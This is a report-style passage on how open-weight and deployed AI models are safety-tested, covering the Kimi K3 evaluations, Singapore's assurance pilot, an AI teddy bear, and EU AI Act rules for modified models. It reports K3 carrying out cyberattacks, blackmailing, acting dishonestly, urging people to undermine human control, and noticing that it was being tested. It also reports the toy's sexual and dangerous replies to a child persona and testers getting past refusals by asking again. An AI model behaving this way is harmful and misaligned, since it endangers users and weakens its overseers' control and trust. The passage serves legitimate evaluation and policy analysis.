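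*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a robot that looks after patients. The median rate of safety violations was 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for the 26 closed ones. The middle half of the closed models all had lower rates than the median open-weight model, so the gap was not due to a few outliers. The worst closed model, an old version of GPT-3.5, had a violation rate of 93.3%, so a model's age matters as well as whether its weights are open.

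These figures suggest that a builder who starts from open weights should expect to do more safety work than one who rents a closed model. They don't show that publishing the weights caused the difference. The closed models may have had better safety training, or their developers' servers may have blocked some requests before the model answered.

### Ten days with Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and said it would release the weights by July 27. For about ten days, outsiders could test the model while Moonshot could still decide to withhold the weights. On July 23, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published joint results on how well K3 could carry out cyberattacks.

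One of the two tests CAISI (2026) describes is ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. At the most serious level, the attacker can run any code on the target. K3 never reached that level, whereas the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. With partial progress counted, K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June, scored 24%.

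In the other test, the institutes had K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it six and seven times.

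The institutes concluded from one success in ten attempts that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Real networks would usually be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure there was a route through it.

The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. To measure the full ability of the American closed models, they had to switch off protective systems that ordinary customers cannot switch off. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities, and ordinary customers would get less help from the American models than the scores suggest.

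The tests covered only part of what the institutes would normally examine. CAISI attributes this to the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" without elaborating. One plausible reason is that testing a model on someone else's servers means sending private test material to them. The institutes based their overall estimate of K3's cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, which made it less certain than their estimates for other models. By comparison, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 runs to 21 pages and also covers software engineering, science and mathematics. The published K3 results do not cover biology.

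A second limitation, which even perfect access to Moonshot's service would not have removed, is that the institutes tested K3 as Moonshot had trained it, but anyone with the weights can retrain it. Until the weights were public, only Moonshot could retrain K3 to see how dangerous it could become, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. If Moonshot did so, it does not appear to have published the results. The institutes' scores are therefore better evidence of K3's minimum capabilities than of what someone might eventually retrain it to do.

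The results did not visibly affect the release. Moonshot published the weights on July 26, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), within the period it had announced. The findings also gave Moonshot no strong reason to wait, since K3 was well behind the best closed models. But K3 was ahead of every open-weight model the institutes had tested, so it fits the pattern of small steps that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

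Network defenders were probably the people best able to act on the results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published before K3's weights came out, treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be a little smaller.

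AISI could run GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without using their developers' services, and it planned to test K3 the same way once the weights were public. A government tester's best opportunity to test an open-weight model therefore comes just after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. Moonshot could have avoided this by giving the institutes the weights a few weeks before release.

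Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### The same weights with and without Moonshot's filter

In August, after K3's release, Ajay Agarwal of Anzen Research tested the model in two forms and got very different results. The first was Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter on and the model reasoning before it answered. The second was a copy of the official weights hosted by another company, Together, with no filter and reasoning turned off.

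| What the test measured | Moonshot's service | Weights on another host |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |
| Unsafe requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty under pressure (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

The refusal figures show that testing only the developer's service can be misleading. Moonshot's filter blocked most of the harmless requests, often returning an empty answer, so a tester might have concluded that K3 was far too cautious. Without the filter, K3 refused few harmless requests and most of the unsafe ones, a respectable result for an open-weight model. But a builder who had read only the tests of Moonshot's service would expect 98% of unsafe requests to fail, when about one in seven succeeded without the filter.

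The other three rows are harder to interpret. Agarwal changed the host, the filter and the reasoning setting all at once, so the comparison cannot show which change made K3 less honest or more willing to blackmail. Switching off reasoning may have caused most of the difference. A builder who downloads the weights can leave reasoning on, and might then get results closer to those of Moonshot's service. Testing the unfiltered weights both with and without reasoning would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

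Some of the scenarios may also have been too familiar to K3. In the blackmail test on the downloaded weights, K3 wrote in 91% of episodes that it was being tested. In the 100 episodes Agarwal read, K3 named the published experiment behind the scenario in 42 and Anthropic, which ran that experiment, in 53. K3 may therefore have behaved better than it would in a real situation, although it still sometimes went ahead with the blackmail.

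The audit also shows how little protection a single outside tester has. Agarwal used OpenAI's models both for comparison and to grade K3's answers. The biology questions led OpenAI to revoke the access key for prohibited biological use, apparently because its systems mistook the safety test for misuse. Agarwal invited Moonshot to comment on August 6 and published four days later without a reply. Agarwal worked alone, tested K3 without tools and left out the item-by-item records of its answers on dangerous knowledge, so the audit's exact figures need confirmation. The large gap in refusals is more reliable, because empty answers from a filter are easy to recognise.

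Agarwal's refusal rates are compatible with the government results, in which safeguards did nothing to prevent attempted cyberattacks, because the tests were different. Agarwal measured refusals with short written requests, many of them obviously unsafe, while the institutes gave K3 tools and a technical task to carry out. A model can learn to refuse such requests and still treat a cyberattack as ordinary engineering. The institutes' test is much closer to real use at Cursor, whose customers give an agent access to their code and a command line.

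### What a builder receives

A company that builds on open weights usually receives the files, a licence and a model card. The card is the main way the original developer can share what it knows about the model, but cards often also make the recipient responsible for testing. NVIDIA, which offers Kimi K2.5 to its own customers, tells them in its card for the model that putting it into a product requires further testing with data from the intended use. Meta likewise tells developers in its Llama 4 card to run safety tests suited to their own applications before they deploy the model.

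This is sound advice about application tests, but it doesn't help a small company find out whether the model can give dangerous information about pathogens, or how much retraining will weaken its refusals. A builder can plan sensible tests only if the card lists what the original developer tested, under which conditions, and where the model failed.

Most model cards explain much less. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a card, and 75.2% had a section or field on safety, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. More popular models did not have better safety documentation. The developer mattered far more than popularity. Meta and Google generally used more safety terms in their cards than Alibaba's Qwen team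 did.

Even the 75.2% figure is generous as a measure of how much developers report about their tests. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often contain only a warning that the model may produce harmful content, and don't describe what the developer tried, what went wrong or what kind of attack broke the safeguards. The notes company from the first section could not design a test from such a warning. It would need to know, for example, that the model refused direct requests for dangerous drug combinations but answered them when the user claimed to be writing a novel.

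Model cards also tend to omit which other models influenced the one they describe. A developer may train its model on another model's answers, or use another model to judge which answers are good, and the new model can pick up that model's refusal patterns. Chae and colleagues call this "hidden heritage". When Cursor launched Composer 2, it made a more basic omission by not naming the model whose weights it had used.

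Copies of this information can also become outdated. On January 29, soon after releasing Kimi K2.5, Moonshot removed the model's default system prompt because it might cause "unexpected behaviours". A note at the top of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) card records the change, and at least one other Hugging Face user has republished the card with that note. But people who copied the model earlier may still have the old prompt.

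Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would name the models a new one descends from, explain where its safety training came from and describe how it behaved under realistic attempts at misuse. They would combine the card with a use policy and a licence that makes the policy binding, since common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 leave little room for restrictions on use. They accept that developers may still report selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by the sites that host the models.

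The part about descent would be the easiest to adopt, because a modifier always knows which model it started from. The part about behaviour takes more work, and each modifier would have to repeat some of it. With a full safety card for Kimi K2.5, Cursor could have repeated Moonshot's tests on Composer 2 and published the differences.

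## Testing the finished product: Singapore's pilot, a talking toy and election chatbots

NVIDIA and Meta tell companies that build on the models they offer to test their own applications. Makers of aircraft and medical devices likewise judge a system in the setting where people will use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with the "upstream" work of AI developers, who mostly test what a general model can do before anyone has chosen a use for it.

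Their example is a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home, it would be close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its engineers would limit the force it can apply. In the factory, maintenance staff would probably be most at risk, and the most important precaution might be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. Engineers would need to know where the robot will be used to choose between these precautions.

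Downstream engineers start from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong rate. They work backwards to the faults that could cause it, such as a sticking valve, and forwards from each known fault to its effects. They then write a safety case, which argues from evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a defined setting.

ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, allows engineers to analyse a part without knowing where it will go, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that might sit at every wheel of a car, only at the rear wheels, or on the rear axle with or without motors at the front. Analysing every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, which is a strong reason to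 leave application tests to the deployer. This argument applies to accidents as well as misuse, so it is broader than Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety is not a property of the model.

The traditional methods are also hard to apply to AI, because they depend on seeing how a design works, and no engineer can trace a fault through billions of weights as they would through a pump. McDermid and colleagues therefore suggest that upstream testers report the general kinds of failure they find, so that downstream engineers can work out what these mean in their own setting. For example, if testers report that models often do worse on data unlike their training data, the engineers of a self-driving car developed in France would ask whether German road signs differ enough to matter.

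### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a trial of this kind of testing. It matched 17 organisations that deploy AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), about half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore and the rest came from eight other places, including France, Canada and the United States. The testers had to examine the whole application, not just the underlying model, and could not belong to the organisation that built or deployed it.

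Sixteen of the 17 products were already in use, seven of them only in beta or with a limited group of people. Most were tools for an organisation's own staff, and for 12 of the 17, a person checked or acted on the output. Deployers worried most about inaccurate or incomplete answers, but their other concerns varied a lot. Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities, wanted to avoid offending religious and racial sensitivities. Checkmate, a service that tells people whether a message is a scam, worried that fraudsters would trick it into labelling their messages as genuine.

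Ready-made sets of test questions were little help with risks like these. Testers used them for only five of the 17 products, mostly to check for general problems such as toxic language. More often, testers wrote questions for the particular product or simulated unusual situations.

IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot can't show how safe the 17 products were. It is still good evidence of how deployers can test and what they find difficult. Two of the case studies describe the testing in some detail.

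#### Summaries of colonoscopy reports

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, uses a fine-tuned version of Claude to summarise colonoscopy and tissue reports. The tool extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of a patient's polyps, and recommends follow-up according to American guidelines. The hospital hoped to use the tool widely without having someone check every summary, so it needed an automatic test it could trust.

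It had been using a popular open-source measure of summary quality. According to the pilot's main report, such measures may give every important claim equal weight. A summary that gets the number of polyps wrong could still score well, even though that one error might make it useless.

AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the consulting company SoftServe split the test in two. SoftServe compared the extracted facts with answers prepared by the hospital and its medical experts, and compared the recommendations separately. It also turned the guidelines into a computer program that could work out which recommendation should follow from a given set of facts.

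Sometimes the tool made the right recommendation even though it had got a fact wrong. This can happen when several criteria point to the same recommendation. A tester who looked only at the recommendations would have passed these cases, but the same mistake might lead to the wrong follow-up for another patient. SoftServe also thought the hospital's prompt might fit some cases too closely, but said this would need further investigation. A test of Claude alone would have included neither that prompt nor the hospital's reports, so it could not have measured how often the tool gets facts wrong.

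The test took only about 30 hours of staff time and used about 100 anonymised reports, but a fault that affects one report in 100 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size. SoftServe also found that its program had left out some unusual cases. The hospital would need to keep asking its experts, who were busy, to label more reports.

#### A chatbot for airport passengers

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. A filter screens each question, and the chatbot then looks up information that the airport maintains. A language model writes the answer, which goes through a check before the traveller sees it.

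Two companies tested it, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025). PRISM Eval, from Paris, acted as an attacker. Its software sent about 27,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in six categories, including hate, illegal activities and disinformation, and adjusted them based on the replies. Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, imitated ordinary travellers in about 100 conversations on each topic.

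Guardrails AI used the airport's own records to check whether AskMax invented information. It split each answer into separate claims and looked for each one in the records that AskMax was supposed to use. It also counted how often AskMax refused questions it could have answered from those records. An original developer could test whether its model tends to invent things, but it could run neither of these checks because it would not have the records.

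The results were hard to interpret. PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps needed to get an undesirable answer, but the industry has no accepted standard for how many steps are enough. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with bare models from its own ranking, but warned that a chatbot with filters and a lookup system is quite different from a bare model. The airport had to judge the results by its own expectations.

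For PRISM Eval's half of the work, the airport's staff and PRISM Eval each spent about 50 hours. The chatbot's developer also spent about a week connecting the two systems. Partway through, PRISM Eval upgraded its platform and the airport's test scripts stopped working.

Even 27,000 prompts can miss rare faults. If each prompt has an independent 0.01% chance of triggering a failure, it takes about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing that failure at least once. In the pilot's main report, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, puts the number at about 10,000 for each kind of risk, but that many prompts would give only about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000). Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases, which is enough to find common mistakes but too few to learn much about rare ones.

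### The Singapore government's own framework

Singapore's government also builds chatbots, and its technology agency, GovTech, developed a method for testing them. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) advise organisations to start by listing the harms that matter for their product. A maker of aerospace parts may not care much about hateful content but can't tolerate wrong technical details. Some factual errors are acceptable in a companion chatbot on social media, but hateful content could harm its users.

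GovTech chose to test its own chatbots for undesirable content, specialised advice and political content. It included political content, which would be an odd choice for many companies, because Singapore expects its public service to be apolitical. The test prompts included Singlish, the local form of English, and followed Singapore's legal definitions. One was a request, in local slang, for a supplier of drug-laced vapes. An American or French developer might not understand that request, let alone think to include it.

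Goh and colleagues then tested two public-facing chatbots. They used 1,600 basic prompts and made another 33,600 by applying common attack techniques to them. The two chatbots responded quite differently because they had different configurations and purposes. The testing also found risks early enough for the teams to fix them before release.

A general-purpose safety filter can miss answers that are unsuitable for a particular product. Goh and colleagues imagine a shop's refund chatbot that replies kindly and sensibly to a customer who mentions self-harm. A filter would pass the reply, but the shop may not want its refund chatbot to handle such a conversation at all. Only the deployer can decide that, and the test has to reflect the decision.

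GovTech's method treats the application as a closed box. Testers send in questions and judge the answers, as a user would, which makes it easy to run the same test on many products. The AI Verify Foundation recommends also checking the steps inside the application where possible. The hospital's experience supports the foundation's advice, at least for high-stakes products, because a closed-box test would have missed that some correct recommendations rested on wrong facts.

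Goh and colleagues worry that if their work makes deployers better at testing, the developers of the most advanced models may do less of it, so they stress that application tests should complement the developers' own evaluations. The concern is reasonable because their framework deliberately leaves a lot out. They advise deployers to concentrate on concrete, present-day harms and on attacks that an ordinary or fairly knowledgeable user might try. Passing such tests doesn't show whether the model underlying a government chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, and GovTech's teams aren't equipped to find out.

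### A teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund published its tests of four AI toys, including Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. Companies market such toys for children aged 3 to 12, but *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) points out that the toys largely use the same technology as chatbots for adults, which OpenAI itself did not recommend for children.

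The National (2025) reports that Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and, in conversations lasting more than ten minutes, discussed sexually explicit subjects in depth. It also told the researchers where to find knives and pills. According to Futurism's *Bear Market*, it explained several sexual fetishes and then asked the user, supposedly a child, which would be the most fun to explore. The researchers used persistent but simple prompting, not specialist attack methods.

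FoloToy built the bear on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. OpenAI suspended the company for breaking its rules against endangering or sexualising minors. FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and its other AI soft toys, and told PIRG it was auditing the safety of all its products. It did not reply to The New York Times' request for comment, and little is publicly known about what testing it did before the bear went on sale.

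FoloToy could almost certainly have found the fault sooner. A few people could have done the test by talking to the teddy bear for an hour, without access to the model's weights or any knowledge of machine learning. FoloToy also knew the most important fact, that the user would be a child. GPT-4o can reasonably tell an adult how to light a match, so someone testing the model alone would not count that answer as a failure.

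Testing such a product before release is feasible. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) mentions that, in the follow-up to Singapore's pilot, the testing firm AIDX examined MangaChat, a chatbot that offers emotional support to children and young people.

OpenAI also had a chance to notice, because GPT-4o ran on its servers. According to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said that its rules apply to every developer using its API and that it monitors and enforces them. Yet the suspension came only after PIRG's findings. One toy's conversations are a tiny part of OpenAI's traffic, and the same sexual content might be acceptable in a product for adults. But FoloToy's standing instructions to the model probably made clear that it was playing a children's toy. OpenAI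 could have searched for products with such instructions and checked their conversations for sexual content. It is not publicly known whether it did anything like this.

It could also have asked questions before giving FoloToy access. PIRG later tried signing up as a developer with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI and found little vetting, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. AI companies could reasonably require a customer that says it is making a toy to show that someone has tested the toy, though requiring a safety test from every new customer would be excessive.

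By December Kumma was on sale again. PIRG found that it no longer taught children to light matches or talked about fetishes, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. This may be because FoloToy added better safeguards or because a different model behaved better. FoloToy said on its website that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to AFP. But Futurism reports that FoloToy was still advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1, although OpenAI said the company's access remained revoked. A parent therefore could not find out which original developer's safety tests were relevant.

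The switch also shows the limits of a suspension. OpenAI can immediately cut off a deployer's access to its model, which Moonshot could not do with Kimi because the weights were published. But OpenAI can't stop the deployer from going to a competitor.

Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews children's media, tested AI toys other than Kumma and judged 27% of their responses inappropriate for children, including some that involved self-harm and drugs. All the toys had safeguards for sensitive subjects, so their makers had recognised the risk, but the safeguards did not work well enough. A maker can discover such failures only by testing the finished toy. PIRG wants outside testers to examine AI toys before they go on sale.

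### Chatbots that answer voters' questions

It was harder to say who should have caught the fault because FoloToy and OpenAI were separate companies. Responsibility can be unclear even when one company makes both the model and the product. For example, shortly before an election, a non-profit might ask a company's chatbot how to register and where to vote, and find that many of the answers are wrong.

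Suppose also that the non-profit sent some of its questions through the API instead of the public website. The company might reply that the test was unfair because the website has safeguards that the API lacks.

How well a chatbot answers questions about voting depends heavily on the product around the model. After the model's training ends, a state may change a registration deadline or a county may move a polling place. The model may then need a search tool to find the new information, or the product may need a notice that sends the voter to an official website. Testing the model without these features could show what it learned in training, but not what a voter would see.

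Such a reply could be right, since the same model can behave very differently on different services, as Kimi K3 did. But if missing safeguards were the main cause, the website should do noticeably better. If it did not, the errors might come from the model's memory, from poor search results or from the way the model used them. To separate these causes, a tester would need to ask the same questions on the same day through both versions, with the search tool on and off. The company would be much better placed to do this than a non-profit, since it could also see which safeguards were active and which web pages the model read.

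The same reply should worry the company's business customers. Anyone who builds a voter-information service on the model would use the API, so if some safeguards are missing there, they need to know and add their own. Testing through the API is a good way to find out what such a customer would start with, even if it doesn't reliably show what visitors to the website see.

Neumann and Singh write in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) that faults of this kind are hard to trace because each party usually sees only the parts it manages, while harm can come from how the parts interact. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells their company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's software classifies the situation as a crisis. The language model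 then writes a suitable response to a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about someone who was having a stressful day. The model did what it was supposed to do, so testing it alone would not have prevented the mistake.

Testing the whole chatbot would reveal the unnecessary report but might not show which part to repair. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to examine both the final output and how the parts affect one another. This would require the companies involved to share records they now keep to themselves.

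### What deployers can and cannot do

A deployer knows who its users are and how a bad answer would harm them. It can also learn from real use once the product is running. The AI Verify Foundation suggests looking at cases where staff ignore or overrule an AI tool's output. If doctors at the hospital keep changing one kind of recommendation, they are in effect testing the tool every day at no extra cost. But not every application keeps detailed enough records for this, and the deployer may have to remove personal information before anyone can use the records.

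Before release, the main difficulty is finding suitable test material. The table shows how many of the pilot's 17 products ran into each problem.

| Problem during testing | Products affected |
|---|---|
| Finding or creating relevant test data | 13 |
| Slow or limited access to the application | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions | 5 |
| No detailed view of the steps inside the application | 4 |
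| Getting time from human experts | 4 |
| Different results when repeating a test | 3 |

Money was a fairly small obstacle. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work, spread over two to four weeks, though a few took several hundred hours. Computing and running the models does not seem to have cost much. An airport or a bank can easily afford this. A small toymaker would notice the cost, but 100 hours is still not much work for a product it intends to sell to children.

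Skill is harder to find. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS said the hard part of testing was knowing which tests to run and how to interpret them, and that running them was easy. Fourteen of the pilot's testers used a language model to grade answers, which is quick but requires careful instructions and regular comparison with human judgement. Guardrails AI needed three or four rounds of adjustment before its automatic grading matched the airport's criteria.

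Deployers can get help with testing. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* explains how to test for five common risks before launch, and advises on how much testing to do and what score is good enough. GovTech is building a shared testing platform, called Litmus, so that government teams don't each have to develop their own tests. In May 2026 Singapore announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, which should make it easier for a deployer without expertise to choose one.

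By May 2026, Singapore's programme had supported tests of only 30 applications, apparently including the original 17. The participants volunteered, and many were banks, hospitals or other large organisations with a reputation to protect. Their experience shows what a willing deployer can do, but it is a poor guide to how many deployers test at all. FoloToy may be closer to the typical small company that rents a model and puts it into a product.

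Even with practice, a deployer can't see inside a closed model. The hospital can measure how often its tool miscounts polyps and can rewrite the tool's instructions, but it can't examine Claude's weights to find out why the mistake happens. The deployer may not control the software around the model either. The hospital's tool runs on a government platform called PAIR, which has no built-in way to automate SoftServe's checks, so regular testing would require either substantial technical work or extra steps for the doctors.

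The original developer could make the deployer's work easier by passing on what it already knows, as McDermid and colleagues suggest. PIRG noted that safeguards can fail during long conversations, and some of its sessions with Kumma lasted up to an hour. A toymaker that tests its bear only with single questions would probably miss such failures. If OpenAI warned toymakers about this weakness before they started building, they would know to test the bear in conversations as long as a child might have with it.

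## The European Union's rule on who answers for a modified model

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes some of this sharing compulsory and divides safety duties between those who supply general-purpose models and those who build products with them. A company that retrains someone else's model could belong to either group, and the Act doesn't specify when it starts to count as a supplier. In 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued a rule of thumb for this based on training compute.

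### Duties for models and duties for systems

The Act treats a model as one component of a finished product, called a system. An organisation that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is the model's "provider", even if it is based outside the EU.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities on how it trained and tested the model. It must write separate documentation for companies that build on the model, covering the model's intended tasks and limitations. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence don't have to write either set of documentation, unless the model is one of the most powerful.

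Only providers of the most powerful models have a duty to look for dangers. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk to public health, safety or society. Its provider must evaluate it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and reduce the risks it finds. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the provider publishes the weights.

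The duties for systems depend on what the system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assisting in surgery. The company that builds such a product must manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes how the builder would use the model developer's documentation to make its own risk assessment. An organisation that uses the product, such as a hospital, must monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. (The Act calls only this last organisation a "deployer", and the builder is the system's provider.)

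Most products face few duties or none. The European Commission repeats a drafting-stage estimate that 85% of AI systems would have no requirements. The high-risk duties haven't started yet, because a law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and to August 2028 for safety components of regulated products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The division of duties is sensible, since it gives the general tests to the party with the model and the application tests to the party with the product, but only the model duties apply for now.

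### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on July 18, 2025, treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much training compute as the original model.

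The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly. Such a modification probably also involves a lot of new data, which the original developer's copyright policy and data summary wouldn't cover. If the original model carried systemic risk, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how so much extra training would affect that risk. Opponents of California's SB 1047 had made the same point about modifications of any size.

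The threshold is a proportion because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. A fixed number would cover small changes to large models and miss big changes to small ones. The consultation draft used a fixed number, about 3 × 10^21 operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original carries systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. These figures are usually stricter than a third of the original's actual compute. For example, if the original took 10^26 operations, a third of that is 3.3 × 10^25, ten times the higher fallback figure. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore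 unintentionally make its customers legally responsible for the models they modify.

The new provider has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data used for that modification. These documents are meant to add to what the original developer has already written. This works less well for open-weight models, because the original developer may have been exempt from writing anything.

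A modifier that crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The guidelines don't specify how far the modifier can rely on the original developer's tests. If the original model carried no systemic risk, a modifier that crosses the threshold must complete paperwork but usually has no duty to test for dangerous capabilities.

It can also be unclear who modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through an API. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control over the weights, which the original developer keeps in this case, may be an important factor. If the Commission treated such fine-tuning as the original developer's own work, the duty would fall on the party that can most easily retest the modified model.

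The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. The rule for modifiers appears unchanged since 2025. Mayer Brown gives two 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, April 28 and July 18, but describes no change for modifiers. The July date may be a mistake, since the original guidelines came out on July 18, 2025.

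### Composer 2 and the 25% line

Cursor described its retraining of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as a share of the total compute behind Composer 2, whereas the rule compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used for the original model. If the modifier supplies a share *s* of the total, the original developer supplied 1 − *s*, and the ratio between them is *s*/(1 − *s*). This equals one third when 3*s* = 1 − *s*, so the rule's one-third threshold corresponds to 25% of the total.

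| Modification | Modifier's share of total compute | Ratio to the original's compute | Compared with the one-third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 85% | 5.7 | 17 times the line |
| Composer 2 | 75% | 3 | 9 times the line |
| A modification exactly on the line | 25% | 0.33 | Equal |
| A large fine-tune | 10% | 0.11 | One third of the line |
| A typical fine-tune | 1% | 0.01 | About one thirty-third of the line |

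Composer 2 is far above the threshold on these figures, although Cursor may not have counted compute as the guidelines do. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. It is unclear whether this includes the compute Composer 2 used to attempt tasks during reinforcement learning. For systemic-risk models, the guidelines count more, including compute used to generate private training examples that the developer later discarded. They exclude safety tests and failed experiments. But Composer 2 would fall below the threshold only if Cursor's countable compute were almost 90% lower than its statement implies, so the counting method probably doesn't change the answer.

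A better question is whether a coding model is general-purpose. The Commission usually treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines count code as text, so Composer 2 can meet the second condition. However, they exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or modelling the weather.

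Composer 2 still seems to be a general model, though Cursor could argue that programming is a narrow set of tasks too. It takes instructions in ordinary language, searches the web and can write programs for almost any purpose. It also began as a general model, and would have had to lose many of its abilities to stop being one. Cursor could check whether it is still general by giving it the same general tests that developers give other language models.

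Under the guidelines, a model is on the market once its provider builds it into a product it offers in the EU, so it doesn't matter that Composer 2.5 is available only inside Cursor's products.

Cursor's duties would depend on Composer 2's total compute, which can't be calculated from the percentages alone. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train borrowed weights counts toward the new model's total. If Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot, Composer 2's total is four times that of Kimi K2.5, and it exceeds 10^25 if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24. Cursor would then apparently have to evaluate Composer 2 for systemic risks, even if Moonshot had no such duty for the original. If the total is lower, Cursor would have only the documentation, copyright and data duties.

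The guidelines could also work for a model that changes several times a day. They treat all of a provider's later versions of a model as the same model, and allow the provider to combine continuous checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before important decisions.

### Small changes that the rule misses

The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for how general and capable a model is. It chose compute anyway because many companies have to work out whether the rules apply to them, and compute is a single number they can estimate fairly easily. A Commission spokesperson gave much the same reason in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, which cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above the 10^23 threshold. Judging the behaviour of every modified model would take far more work than estimating its compute.

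The Commission expected that few modifications would initially meet the criterion, which it described as mainly forward-looking. Composer 2 shows that the rule can cover very large-scale retraining. But it can miss fine-tuning that uses little compute yet removes a model's refusals or, as with Toolformer, adds considerably to its abilities. Putting new software around a model takes no training compute.

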